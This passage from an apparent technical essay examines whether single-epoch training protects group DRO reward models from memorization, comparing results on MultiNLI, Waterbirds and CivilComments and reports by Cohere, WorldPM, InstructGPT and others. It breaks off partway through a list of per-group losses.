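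Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasizes the rare group at the expense of the others. The smallest group in MultiNLI has 1,521 examples and the largest has 67,376, so sampling the groups equally draws each example in the smallest group about 44 times as often as one in the largest. Upweighting keeps this ratio even after the model has learned the rare examples, whereas group DRO can shift weight to other groups as long as their training losses are still substantial, as they evidently were for BERT after three epochs.

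The BERT models in this comparison trained for three epochs, but Sagawa and colleagues could have selected an earlier checkpoint. Group DRO's test accuracy was 77.7%, the same as in the fixed three-epoch run, which suggests that they selected the third epoch. With checkpoint selection, ERM improved only from 66.0% to 66.4%. Group DRO therefore probably did not perform best after one epoch on this task, although its advantage over ERM could still have been large by then.

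Sagawa and colleagues plotted accuracy throughout training for CelebA, but for MultiNLI they reported only the early-stopped and 20-epoch runs. Group DRO's lead falls from 11.7 points to 0.7 between 3 and 20 epochs, but their results do not show when.

### Later results on text classifiers

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with older ones, including group DRO, on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. The model is again BERT. The paper takes its figures for ERM, group DRO and resampling from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues and follows that benchmark's protocol.

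Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.8% for ERM. On CivilComments it had 70.6%, compared with 63.7% for ERM. Its 9.2-point lead on MultiNLI is slightly smaller than in 2019.

The protocol sets training at 30,000 steps, which is about 4.7 epochs of MultiNLI and 6.5 of CivilComments at the default batch size of 32. But the hyperparameter search varied the batch size from 8 to about 45, so training could have lasted anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 epochs on MultiNLI and from 1.6 to 9.2 on CivilComments. Park and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, which may have come well before the end of training. These results support group DRO's advantage after a few epochs, but they do not isolate the effect of a single epoch.

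These results also weaken the 2019 finding about upweighting. A resampling baseline with access to group labels reached 72.3% on MultiNLI, well above ERM, and 73.3% on CivilComments, above group DRO. The protocol searched over learning rate, batch size and dropout for each method, whereas the 2019 experiments fixed BERT's learning rate and batch size, so the earlier failure of upweighting may have depended on the training settings. Group DRO beat ERM on both text datasets, but changing the group weights during training did not always work better than resampling.

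### From classifiers to reward models

The large gains on images depended on extreme imbalance. Equal sampling raised the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training draws to 25%. Preference data is much less imbalanced by length. With the mix in Zhao and colleagues' test pairs, equal sampling would raise the share of pairs with a shorter preferred answer only from about 42% to 50%. Equal sampling, which provided most of the benefit on Waterbirds, would then have little effect, and any large gain would have to come from the changing weights. MultiNLI is the better precedent for length, since the changing weights made the difference there in the 2019 comparison. A rarer group of preference pairs would be more like the image tasks.

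Part of the gain on Waterbirds may also have come from correcting class imbalance. Landbirds on land make up 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, so a model can do fairly well by favouring the landbird label. Preference pairs have no such common label, and a reward model cannot lower the Bradley-Terry loss by giving every answer a higher score.

The datasets also differ in label quality. Sagawa and colleagues removed MultiNLI examples on which annotators had reached no consensus, as is usual, whereas preference datasets often contain close or disputed comparisons. Group DRO can still help when labels are noisy. Park and colleagues tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, with 25% label noise and colour as a misleading clue to the label. At the weakest of four levels of correlation between colour and label, group DRO reached 73.1% on the worst group and ERM reached 30.9%. Those runs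 lasted about 18 epochs at the default batch size, and the noise was not concentrated in any one group. Preference labels may be noisier in some groups than in others, which is a harder problem for group DRO because it puts more weight on groups with high losses.

The 2019 experiments also used a far smaller model, a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters, while the reward models that Zhao and colleagues tested had 7 and 9 billion. A larger model may need fewer passes to memorize a small group, but it may also start with better features for judging an answer. The BERT results cannot show which effect is stronger.

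Finally, Waterbirds had an unusually convenient validation set. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed set. If the set's 1,199 images had followed the training mix, only about 14 would have been waterbirds on land, so each would have changed that group's accuracy by about 7 points.

Delzer and Bender compared group DRO with other methods on image tasks and kept the shortcut in their validation data. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable. They applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, so they did not test short training from the start. Their warning about tuning still applies to reward models. Training for exactly one epoch removes the need to choose a stopping point, but developers still have to choose the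 learning rate and the step size for the group weights, and they may have very few validation pairs from a rare group to guide them.

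## How closely does a reward model fit its data in one epoch?

After one epoch, a reward model usually still misranks a large share of new preference pairs, so its loss on them is far from zero. Its loss on the pairs it trained on could be much lower. The overparameterization failure depends on this training loss, but developers seldom publish it, so most evidence about how close reward models come to the failure is indirect.

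### Two measures of training loss

During a first epoch, training programs record the loss on each batch just before the model first trains on it, as they probably did in the one-epoch image runs. Late in the epoch, this pre-update loss should be close to the held-out loss, at least if the pairs share no prompts or answers. Vanishing training loss refers instead to the finished model's loss on all its training pairs. That loss could vanish even if the pre-update loss is high, because a model could memorize each pair right after first seeing it.

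Held-out accuracy gives a lower limit for the held-out loss, and so roughly for the pre-update loss late in the epoch. The Bradley-Terry loss is at least 0.693 on any pair the model ranks incorrectly, and it is above zero on the rest. Therefore

average loss > 0.693 × error rate.

The Qwen reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested misranked 43.12% of the pairs with a shorter preferred answer, so its held-out loss on that group was at least 0.299. It misranked 19.28% of the other group, so its held-out loss there was at least 0.134.

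The actual losses were probably higher, since a model is rarely certain about every pair it gets right. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked how well the score differences of Anthropic's reward models predicted held-out accuracy. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. For example, on pairs where they predicted an 80% chance of being right, they were right about 80% of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

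If a calibrated model is right on 70% of new pairs, its average loss must lie between 0.42 and 0.61. The loss is 0.61 if the model gives its preferred answer a 70% probability on every pair, and 0.42 if it is certain about 40% of the pairs and gives both answers equal probability on the other 60%.

### Disagreement between annotators

Some of this loss would remain however good the model was, because people disagree about which answer is better. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the better answer in each pair, and dropped the comparisons where the crowdworker gave the weakest grade of preference. On about 320 of the remaining comparisons, Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

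A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree, because the model can learn to predict the more popular answer every time, while individual people sometimes choose the other one. Suppose two people label every pair independently and with the same probabilities. If all pairs are equally hard, 63% agreement means that each person picks the more popular answer 75.5% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. The best possible model then has an accuracy of 75.5% and a loss of 0.56. If instead everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 74%, the best possible accuracy is 63% and the loss is 0.51.

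Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs falls between these two cases, so the irreducible loss is between 0.51 and 0.56. A model can reach a lower loss than this on its training pairs only by memorizing how each uncertain label turned out.

These figures are rough. The 63% may understate how predictable the crowdworkers' labels are, because the researchers and crowdworkers may have valued different things. The largest reward model did agree with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because the model's accuracy on them was several points lower than on the full test set.

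### How one epoch became the custom

Bai and colleagues typically trained their reward models for a single epoch. Their main dataset had about 140,000 comparisons, and because none was repeated, the learning curve also showed how accuracy grew with the amount of data. Accuracy grew roughly log-linearly, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. The models had already been trained on preference data before this epoch, in a stage called preference model pretraining.

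Malik and colleagues cite the papers on two language models, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2, as other examples of one-epoch training. Developers usually stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting, which InstructGPT's developers had also reported. By 2024, several developers were training reward models for two or more epochs, but Malik and colleagues say these developers did not publish the comparisons behind that choice.

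### Two reports on a second epoch

Two reports from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Command A* (2025), a technical report by the AI company Cohere on a language model for businesses, found that reward models tend to memorize heavily, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data.

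The first stage was one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which Cohere relabelled with an ensemble of reward models. It used a batch size of 1,024 and a maximum learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality samples, a batch size of 16 and a maximum learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Cohere does not state how many epochs the second stage lasted, and it published no loss curves for either stage.

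Both stages used soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a choice of winner. In the second stage, the most reliable pairs were labeled 0.999 and reliable ties 0.5. With a label of 0.999, the loss is smallest when the preferred answer's reward is 6.9 higher than the other's, and a larger gap increases the loss. With a label of 0.5, the loss cannot fall below 0.693. Training loss therefore cannot reach zero on such data, although a model can still memorize the labels.

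Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three epochs. They tested them on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to give the one correct answer a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One set of training data, the Tulu mix, had about 270,000 pairs and the other, the Skywork mix, had about 80,000. The average scores were:

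| Base model | Training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

In the first two rows, the second epoch raised the score by 2.9 and 3.5 points. At the highest learning rate, the second epoch lowered it by 2.7 points and the third lowered it by another 3.1. The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance, because elsewhere in the paper two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

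Malik and colleagues found that a third epoch never beat the second, so they used only one or two in their later experiments. Among the best reward models for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, ten had trained for one epoch and eight for two. One epoch was therefore often enough once the other settings were right.

### Why a second epoch can help or hurt

The learning rate is the most likely explanation for the different results. Cohere's peak rate in the first stage was twice the highest rate that Malik and colleagues compared, and at their highest rate a second epoch also hurt the model. At their lowest rate, one epoch seems to have left the model undertrained, because a second epoch raised its score from 57.2 to 60.1 and a single epoch at triple the rate reached 60.0. This explanation is tentative because Cohere does not say which settings led to the collapse, and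 the effect of a learning rate also depends on the batch size.

The number of updates in an epoch matters too. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reward models on three public datasets for at least two epochs each and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The smallest dataset had about 7,000 pairs, or about 55 updates per epoch at a batch size of 128. The largest had about 800,000 pairs, or about 1,560 updates per epoch at a batch size of 512. After 55 updates, a model may still be learning what the labels have in common, so a second epoch can help even if the model also begins to memorize individual pairs.

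Repeating data is also riskier when labels are noisy, because a second pass over random labels teaches the model noise rather than reinforcing a real pattern. GPT-4o labelled the pairs in the Tulu mix, and a single model's labels are probably more consistent than those of many crowdworkers.

Finally, a second epoch can improve accuracy on new pairs while making the loss worse. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new pairs and the score difference is 1 in every pair, which gives a loss of 0.61. If a second epoch raises accuracy to 71% but also raises every score difference to 3, the loss rises to 0.92, because each remaining mistake adds much more loss. Malik and colleagues measured accuracy on a benchmark, which would not reveal this kind of overfitting.

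A third measure is how well the reward models perform in use. At the highest learning rate, the three-epoch model scored 5.8 points below the one-epoch model on RewardBench 2, and the difference in best-of-N sampling was 3.5 points. When Malik and colleagues used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, the results differed by only half a point (60.2 against 60.7).

### A comparison seen only once

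Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace overfitting in reward models to comparisons that are rare in the data. Their simplest example has three options, or arms, with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times but with arm 3 only once.

The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of arm 1's lead over arm 2. Arm 1 won 731 and lost 269, so the loss is smallest at a lead of log(731/269), which is almost exactly 1. Arm 3 appears in only one comparison, against arm 1, so a larger lead for whichever arm won it always lowers the loss. A fully fitted model therefore puts arm 3 either infinitely far below arm 1 or infinitely far above it. In 27% of cases it puts arm 3 above, which is the wrong order.

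Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, a single gradient step on the whole dataset instead makes each arm's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. If arm 3 won its only comparison, the differences are 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. A step size that puts arm 1 exactly 1 ahead of arm 2 gives scores of about 0.50, −0.50 and 0.001. Arm 1 is still well ahead of arm 3, and the loss on the misleading comparison rises from 0.693 to 0.97.

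A real epoch consists of many updates on small batches rather than one step on the whole dataset, but in this example the conclusion also holds for one pass that updates on one comparison at a time. With a step size of 0.01, which Zhu and colleagues used in their simulations, a pass moves arm 3's score by less than 0.01, while the other thousand comparisons bring arm 1's lead over arm 2 close to 1. Arm 3 overtakes arm 1 after about 60 passes, and the loss on arm 3's one comparison drops below 0.01 only after about 7,000.

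Neural networks can memorize much faster than the example suggests. In the example, each arm has its own score, which changes only when that arm comes up. In a reward model, every update changes parameters that affect all the scores, and a large model may have features that single out one pair. The example explains why repetition is dangerous for rare comparisons, but its pass counts do not apply to language models.

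### Overfitting after one to two epochs

Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but replaced the human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored each answer, and they drew the new labels at random from the probabilities those scores implied. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs. Test accuracy did not fall as much on a second dataset of text summaries.

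Drawing labels at random guarantees some irreducible loss, so these runs are a fair test of how repeated training on noisy data affects a reward model. They are weaker evidence about current practice, because the reward models were small and their labels did not come directly from people.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which updates the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In their language model experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If a label is 1 and the model's prediction is 0.6, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss is then smallest when the preferred answer's score is 0.94 higher than the other's, so training no longer pushes the two scores ever further apart. With this method, the held-out loss kept falling until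 training converged.

In the theory behind the method, the model learns the right answer to a common comparison before the label has changed much, while a rare comparison's label moves towards 0.5 before the model has learned anything from it. If training went on forever, every label would end up at 0.5, since Zhu and colleagues prove that training settles only when all scores are equal. In practice, they also went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch.

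Smoothing could harm a small group. If a model with a length bias gives a shorter, preferred answer only a 30% chance, the pair's new label after one epoch is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. The pair now contains almost no information about which answer is better, although it was one of the few that could have corrected the bias. Zhu and colleagues evaluated average performance, which would not reveal such an effect.

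### Fifteen million pairs without repetition

The largest of these single-epoch runs is in *WorldPM*. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, collected about 15 million preference pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs in batches of about 10,000, using no pair more than once.

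The training loss fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For the 72-billion-parameter model, it also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. If the program recorded each batch's loss before the update, as is usual, neither decline can come from memorizing the pairs in that batch. In that case, the models were learning something that applied to new pairs, even late in the epoch.

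Wang and colleagues also split their validation pairs by length. Accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer reached 82% very early and then stayed about the same. On pairs with a shorter preferred answer, it started at only 57% and rose slowly throughout training. At those accuracies, the held-out loss was at least 0.125 on the first group and 0.298 on the second. The models' choices were also more strongly correlated with length than the human votes were, although this reliance tended to weaken with more data and larger models.

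Group DRO should be able to affect training in this situation, because the model kept making errors on pairs from the harder group that it had not yet seen. That group's weight would therefore have kept growing relative to the other group's. But ordinary training was also reducing the gap between the groups, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether group DRO would have reduced it faster.

Wang and colleagues also found that test loss on benchmarks of subjective preference levelled off early or even rose during training. Overfitting through repetition can't explain this, because no pair was repeated. They suggest that the models had moved away from stylistic preferences, such as a liking for longer answers, that some of the benchmarks still rewarded.

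### How far one epoch is from vanishing loss

The pre-update loss is far from zero. A reward model with 70% accuracy has a held-out loss of at least 0.21, or at least 0.42 if it is also calibrated. The example in the vanishing-loss argument was an average training loss of 0.001, which is hundreds of times smaller.

The effects of a second epoch suggest how much loss the model still has on its training pairs after the first. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope on a pair is never larger than the loss itself, so if the model had already fitted every pair, the slopes in a second epoch would be close to zero. But a second epoch changed Malik and colleagues' scores by about 3 points in several runs, and at Cohere it ruined the model, so the first epoch had probably left considerable training loss in both cases. The inference is weaker for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale small slopes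 and can keep changing a model after its loss has become small.

Bai and colleagues typically trained their reward models for one epoch, and group weights still affected the results. Their main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, so they tried multiplying the loss on the harmlessness comparisons by a fixed number. Factors of 2 and 3 gave a higher average accuracy over the two kinds of test data than no reweighting did. A factor of 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. The effect may have been weaker in the largest model because it was closer to fitting both groups, or because it was better at learning both.

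None of these five sources reports the finished model's training loss for each group. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they report accuracy on validation pairs, which doesn't measure memorization of the training pairs. The average training loss cannot replace these figures. If a group makes up 1% of the data and every pair has a loss of 0.5, memorizing the whole group lowers the average only from 0.5 to 0.495. A developer watching the average would not notice, even though group DRO would have lost its training signal on that group.

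## When does one epoch prevent memorization, and when does it not?

One epoch protects group DRO from memorization if every loss used to set the group weights comes from a preference pair unrelated to anything the model has already trained on. Ordinary shuffling of independent pairs meets this condition, but sampling equally from groups of different sizes does not, nor do some common ways of building preference data.

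### Losses on unseen pairs

Suppose training has reached parameters θ, and the next pair comes at random from group g. The online algorithm computes the loss on this pair before it updates θ. If the pair is independent of all earlier ones, θ contains no information about it, so its expected loss is

R(g, θ) = the current model's average loss over all the pairs that group g could produce.

The pre-update loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the group's true loss, though a single value may be far off. Memorizing earlier pairs cannot lower this loss, because it falls only if the model learns something that also holds for new pairs from the group.

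This prevents training loss from approaching zero while held-out loss stays high, which is the problem behind the overparameterization failure. If the loss on unseen pairs approaches zero, so does the held-out loss, and group DRO has nothing to correct. As long as the model keeps misranking new pairs from the small group, those errors keep adding to the group's weight.

The gradient steps are also unbiased, because the gradient on an unseen pair equals, on average, the gradient of the group's true loss. So in a single pass over independent pairs, the convergence guarantee that Sagawa and colleagues proved for convex losses applies to the loss on new data as well as the training loss.

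The argument assumes that the pairs in each group are independent draws from the population the developer cares about, that no pair is repeated, and that the program records each pair's loss before updating the model on that pair. The data can be shuffled, because the next pair is still independent of the ones before it.

It also covers only one run. Developers often make several one-epoch runs with different settings. If they choose a run by its training loss, they favour settings that happened to suit the training pairs, and the chosen run's losses will be slightly too low. The effect is largest for rare groups, whose average losses are noisiest.

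### Too few examples to learn from

A small group can also do badly because it has too few examples to learn from, even if the model memorizes none of them. Suppose 50 training pairs concern a point of law that the base model knows nothing about. After one pass, the loss on these pairs and on new ones may still be near 0.693, the value for a model that scores both answers the same. If the model had memorized the 50 pairs, the loss would have fallen on them but stayed high on new ones.

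If the model has not learned the group, group DRO raises the group's weight, as it should, although more weight can't supply the missing information. If the model has memorized the group, group DRO stops raising that weight or lowers it.

The convergence guarantee gives a sense of how much data a group may need. After T draws from m groups, the expected margin between the achieved worst-group loss and the best possible one is at most

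2m × √(10 × (B² × G² + M² × log m) / T),

where B limits the size of the parameters, G is the steepest slope of the loss and M is the largest loss. Take the model that scores answers by length alone and restrict θ to between −3 and 3, so that B = 3, G = 1 and M = 3.05. With two groups drawn equally, a small group of 2,000 pairs lasts for about 4,000 draws. The bound is then 0.79, which is useless, since a model that ignores its input already has a loss of 0.693. A bound of 0.1 would take about 247,000 draws, half of them from the small group.

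Real training usually does much better than such worst-case bounds. But the calculation shows that 2,000 unseen pairs can give unbiased loss estimates and still be too few to guarantee a good model.

### Passes per group

How many passes a group gets depends on its share of the draws and on its size:

passes per group = total draws × group's share of the draws / group size.

In a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs with 2,000 in the small group, one epoch is 100,000 draws. If each draw is equally likely to come from either group, each pair in the small group is drawn 100,000 × 0.5 / 2,000 = 25 times on average, while each pair in the large group is drawn 50,000 / 98,000, or about 0.51, times.

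At most 2,000 of the 50,000 draws from the small group can be new pairs, so at least 96% of the losses used to set the group's weight come from pairs the model has already trained on. After about 2,800 total draws, less than 3% of the epoch, the next draw from the small group is more likely to be a repeat than a new pair. About 60% of the large group is never drawn.

This can move the group weights in the wrong direction. Suppose that for the first 2,000 draws from each group, the average loss is 0.6 on the small group and 0.3 on the large one. The model then memorizes the small group, whose average loss drops to 0.05 for the remaining 48,000 draws from each group, while the large group's stays at 0.3. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.0001, the small group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.515, then falls to 0.24 by the end of the epoch, no matter how badly the model does on new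 pairs from that group. Real memorization is more gradual, but the weights would move the same way.

The same formula gives the passes for one epoch of equal sampling on four standard datasets, with group sizes from LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*:

| Dataset | Number of groups | Size of smallest group | Passes over smallest group | Passes over largest group |
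|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 56 | 21.4 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | 4 | 1,387 | 29.3 | 0.57 |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 1,521 | 22.6 | 0.51 |
| CivilComments | 4 | 12,731 | 5.3 | 0.45 |

Zhao and colleagues' length groups are much closer in size, with 42% and 58% of the pairs, so equal sampling would give them 1.19 and 0.86 passes. A developer who groups pairs by length alone therefore keeps most of a single epoch's protection against memorization, while one who makes a separate group for a rare kind of prompt can lose nearly all of it.

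The sampling method also affects whether examples repeat within an epoch. A common way to balance groups is to sample with replacement, making as many draws as the dataset has examples. The data loader in MillionTrees, an open-source dataset package, does this because, according to a comment in its code, it would otherwise run out of minority samples. With this method, examples repeat even when the groups are the same size. On average, about 37% of the examples are never drawn in an epoch, and about 37% of the draws are repeats.

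A developer can avoid repetition by shuffling the whole dataset and balancing the groups only through their weights, as in the batch version of the algorithm in *CTC-DRO*. Each pair is then used once, so its loss is measured before the model has trained on it. However, a group with 2% of the pairs appears in few batches, so its weight changes rarely, and each change depends on a handful of losses.

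### What equal sampling implies for the one-epoch image runs

The convergence proof by Sagawa and colleagues relies on equal sampling, and their example commands for the image tasks and MultiNLI turn on group reweighting. Those commands are for the long runs, but the one-epoch runs differed only in length.

The one-epoch result on Waterbirds therefore does not test what happens when a model sees each example only once, because at most 56 of the roughly 1,200 draws of waterbirds on land (under 5%) can have been first draws. Group DRO still did well on the worst group, so about 21 passes over these examples do not necessarily cause the overparameterization failure. The three-epoch MultiNLI run drew each example in the smallest group about 68 times, and group DRO kept a clear advantage there too.

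Repetition may have done so little harm on Waterbirds because the model took only 38 steps, though these largely reused the same few waterbirds on land. In the example with 100,000 preference pairs, batches of 128 would give about 780 updates, and a reward model with billions of parameters could memorize much more in each update. The number of passes over each group measures how far a run departs from single exposure, but there is no fixed number at which training starts to fail.

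### Correlated comparisons in InstructGPT

Reward models can also overfit in a single pass even when no pair repeats. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed this while developing InstructGPT at OpenAI, as reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To collect comparisons faster, they asked each labeller to rank between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 pairs and 9 answers give 36.

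When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit. In a ranking of K answers, each answer occurs in K − 1 pairs, so an answer from a ranking of 9 could contribute to 8 separate updates and its prompt to 36. They note that their reward models tended to overfit after one epoch, so repeating data within the epoch also caused overfitting.

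Pairs from the same ranking are also predictable from one another. In a strict ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. A model that has memorized a score for each answer can rank a pair from that set correctly the first time it sees the pair, without having learned what makes answers good in general. The pre-update loss on that pair then underestimates the loss on new prompts. Because the pairs share a ranking, a labeller who misplaces one answer can also create several wrong pairs at once.

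Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element. The model scores each answer once, the loss averages over all the pairs in the ranking, and one update uses them together, so none of the prompt's answers returns later in the epoch. Averaging also stops a prompt with 9 answers from counting six times as much as one with 4. They report that the model no longer overfitted and that validation accuracy and loss were much better, but they give no figures for the improvement. The change also saved computation, because a ranking of 9 answers needs 9 forward passes instead of one for each of its 36 comparisons.

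Group DRO with equal sampling can undo this remedy. In a ranking of nine answers, the longer answer wins some pairs and loses others, so one prompt contributes pairs to both length groups. A sampler that picks a group and then a pair splits the ranking across batches again. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch, computing the average loss for each group within the batch, and applying the group weights to those averages avoids this.

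### Near-duplicates and edited copies

Pairs that are similar but not identical cause the same problem, and a count of exact repeats will miss them. Users send nearly identical prompts, and developers make edited copies of pairs, for instance by padding or shortening the answers to teach a reward model to ignore length.

Suppose a developer builds a small group of 2,000 pairs by making ten versions of each of 200 originals. One shuffled pass draws each pair once but each original ten times. The model hasn't seen the original when it reaches the first version, so memorization can't have lowered that loss, but it may lower the loss on the other nine. If the developer also samples the two groups equally in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the model trains on some version of each original about 250 times.

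Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters. If each cluster contains c examples and the correlation between losses within a cluster is ρ, then n examples are worth about

n / (1 + (c − 1) × ρ)

independent ones when estimating an average. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.8, the 2,000 pairs are worth about 244. The correction describes only the extra noise in the group's average loss. It does not remove the bias that comes from training on one version before measuring the loss on another.

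That bias can go in either direction. If all the versions have the same preferred answer, memorizing one lowers the loss on the rest. But if an edit reverses the preference, for example by inserting a factual error into the better answer, a model that has memorized the original may be confidently wrong about the copy, which would raise the group's weight too far.

Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and limited each user to 200 prompts, and both precautions also help here. The first would catch many reused templates but would miss a paraphrase. They also assigned all of a user's prompts to the same set (training, validation or test), so that a user's near-identical requests could not appear in more than one. Edited copies can be handled similarly, by assigning all versions of one original to the same set and, within the training set, to the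 same batch.

### Memorization from a single exposure

A large model may memorize a pair after seeing it only once. How much a single update on a pair changes the loss on that pair depends on the step size and on how distinctive the pair is.

For a linear reward model, write φ for the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the other one. If the preferred answer leads by Δ, one gradient step with learning rate η raises that lead by

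η × σ(−Δ) × ‖φ‖²,

where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared feature differences. For a second pair with feature differences ψ, the same step changes the lead by η × σ(−Δ) × (φ · ψ), where φ · ψ multiplies the two sets of differences feature by feature and adds up the products. The model generalizes from the first pair to the second if φ · ψ is large. If φ consists mostly of features peculiar to one pair, the step improves that pair and almost nothing else. The same formulas hold approximately for small steps in a neural network, with φ as the gradient of the score difference.

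Suppose the model misranks a pair, with Δ = −1 and a loss of 1.31. If η‖φ‖² is 0.1, one step lowers the loss only to 1.26. If it is 5, the loss falls to 0.07, and the model has nearly memorized the pair in one step. A larger group weight has the same effect as a larger learning rate, so group DRO makes such memorization more likely for the group it emphasizes. Averaging over a large batch makes it less likely, because each pair contributes a small part of the step.

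Such memorization would not distort the group weights in a true single pass. The pair's loss drops only after the update, so the algorithm never measures the low loss unless the same pair or a closely related one appears later. The loss on the next independent pair still reflects how well the model handles new data. Memorization would still waste some of the data, because the model would learn the pair's peculiarities instead of something that helps with new pairs. But when equal sampling draws a pair repeatedly, its low loss would affect the group weights from the second draw onward.

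The evidence that reward models memorize this fast is indirect. Cohere blamed heavy memorization for the collapse of its reward models in a second epoch, which suggests that one exposure to the data had already had a strong effect. In InstructGPT, a 6-billion-parameter model overfit with three to eight updates per answer. Neither developer reports the loss on a pair just before and just after its only update, which would measure the effect directly.

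### Upsampling over longer runs

Repeated emphasis on a small group can lower worst-group accuracy in longer fine-tuning runs. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell as training went on. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues traced this drop to class balancing, which makes each label equally common in training without using group labels.

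They compared three ways of balancing the classes. Upsampling draws the rarer class more often, upweighting multiplies its loss, and subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the two are the same size. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting both led to what they call a catastrophic collapse in worst-group accuracy during training. Without extensive tuning, both could end up no better than training without balancing. Subsetting did not collapse on CelebA, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because it removed most of the few landbirds on water.

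LaBonte and colleagues believe the cause is overfitting to the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA. Class-balanced upsampling draws each blond image about 3.4 times per epoch, and each toxic comment in CivilComments about 4.4 times. Over their 20 epochs, each blond image is drawn about 67 times and each toxic comment about 88 times. Equal group sampling can draw each example from a rare group 25 times in a single epoch, about as often as seven epochs of their CelebA runs draw each blond image.

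They tested a compromise that supports this explanation, discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. On CivilComments, the best version kept three non-toxic comments for every toxic one, which cut the passes over toxic comments from 4.4 to 2 per epoch. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.6%, higher than that of any of the three simpler methods.

Balancing the groups can also cause the collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that both group-balanced upsampling and upweighting caused it on CelebA and CivilComments, but only upweighting did on MultiNLI. Upweighting does not repeat any example within an epoch, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Putting a large weight on a few noisy examples can do similar damage, and Hill and colleagues suggest that this happened on MultiNLI.

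These results do not show that one epoch is unsafe. LaBonte and colleagues deliberately trained until the loss was close to zero, about 0.001 on CelebA and CivilComments, and they say that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. They also used fixed weights, unlike group DRO.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation with 1,200 noise features. Equal group sampling worked well only if they stopped training at the right time, while discarding majority examples stayed reliable. On CivilComments, they trained BERT for up to seven epochs and chose the best epoch and settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Equal group sampling reached 72.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 61.3% for ERM. Several passes over a small group can therefore help, provided the developer has enough validation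 data from that group to tell when further passes stop helping.

### Comparing three losses for each group

A developer can check for memorization by measuring three losses separately for each group:

1. The pre-update loss, counting only first draws and only those late in the epoch, when the model is nearly finished.
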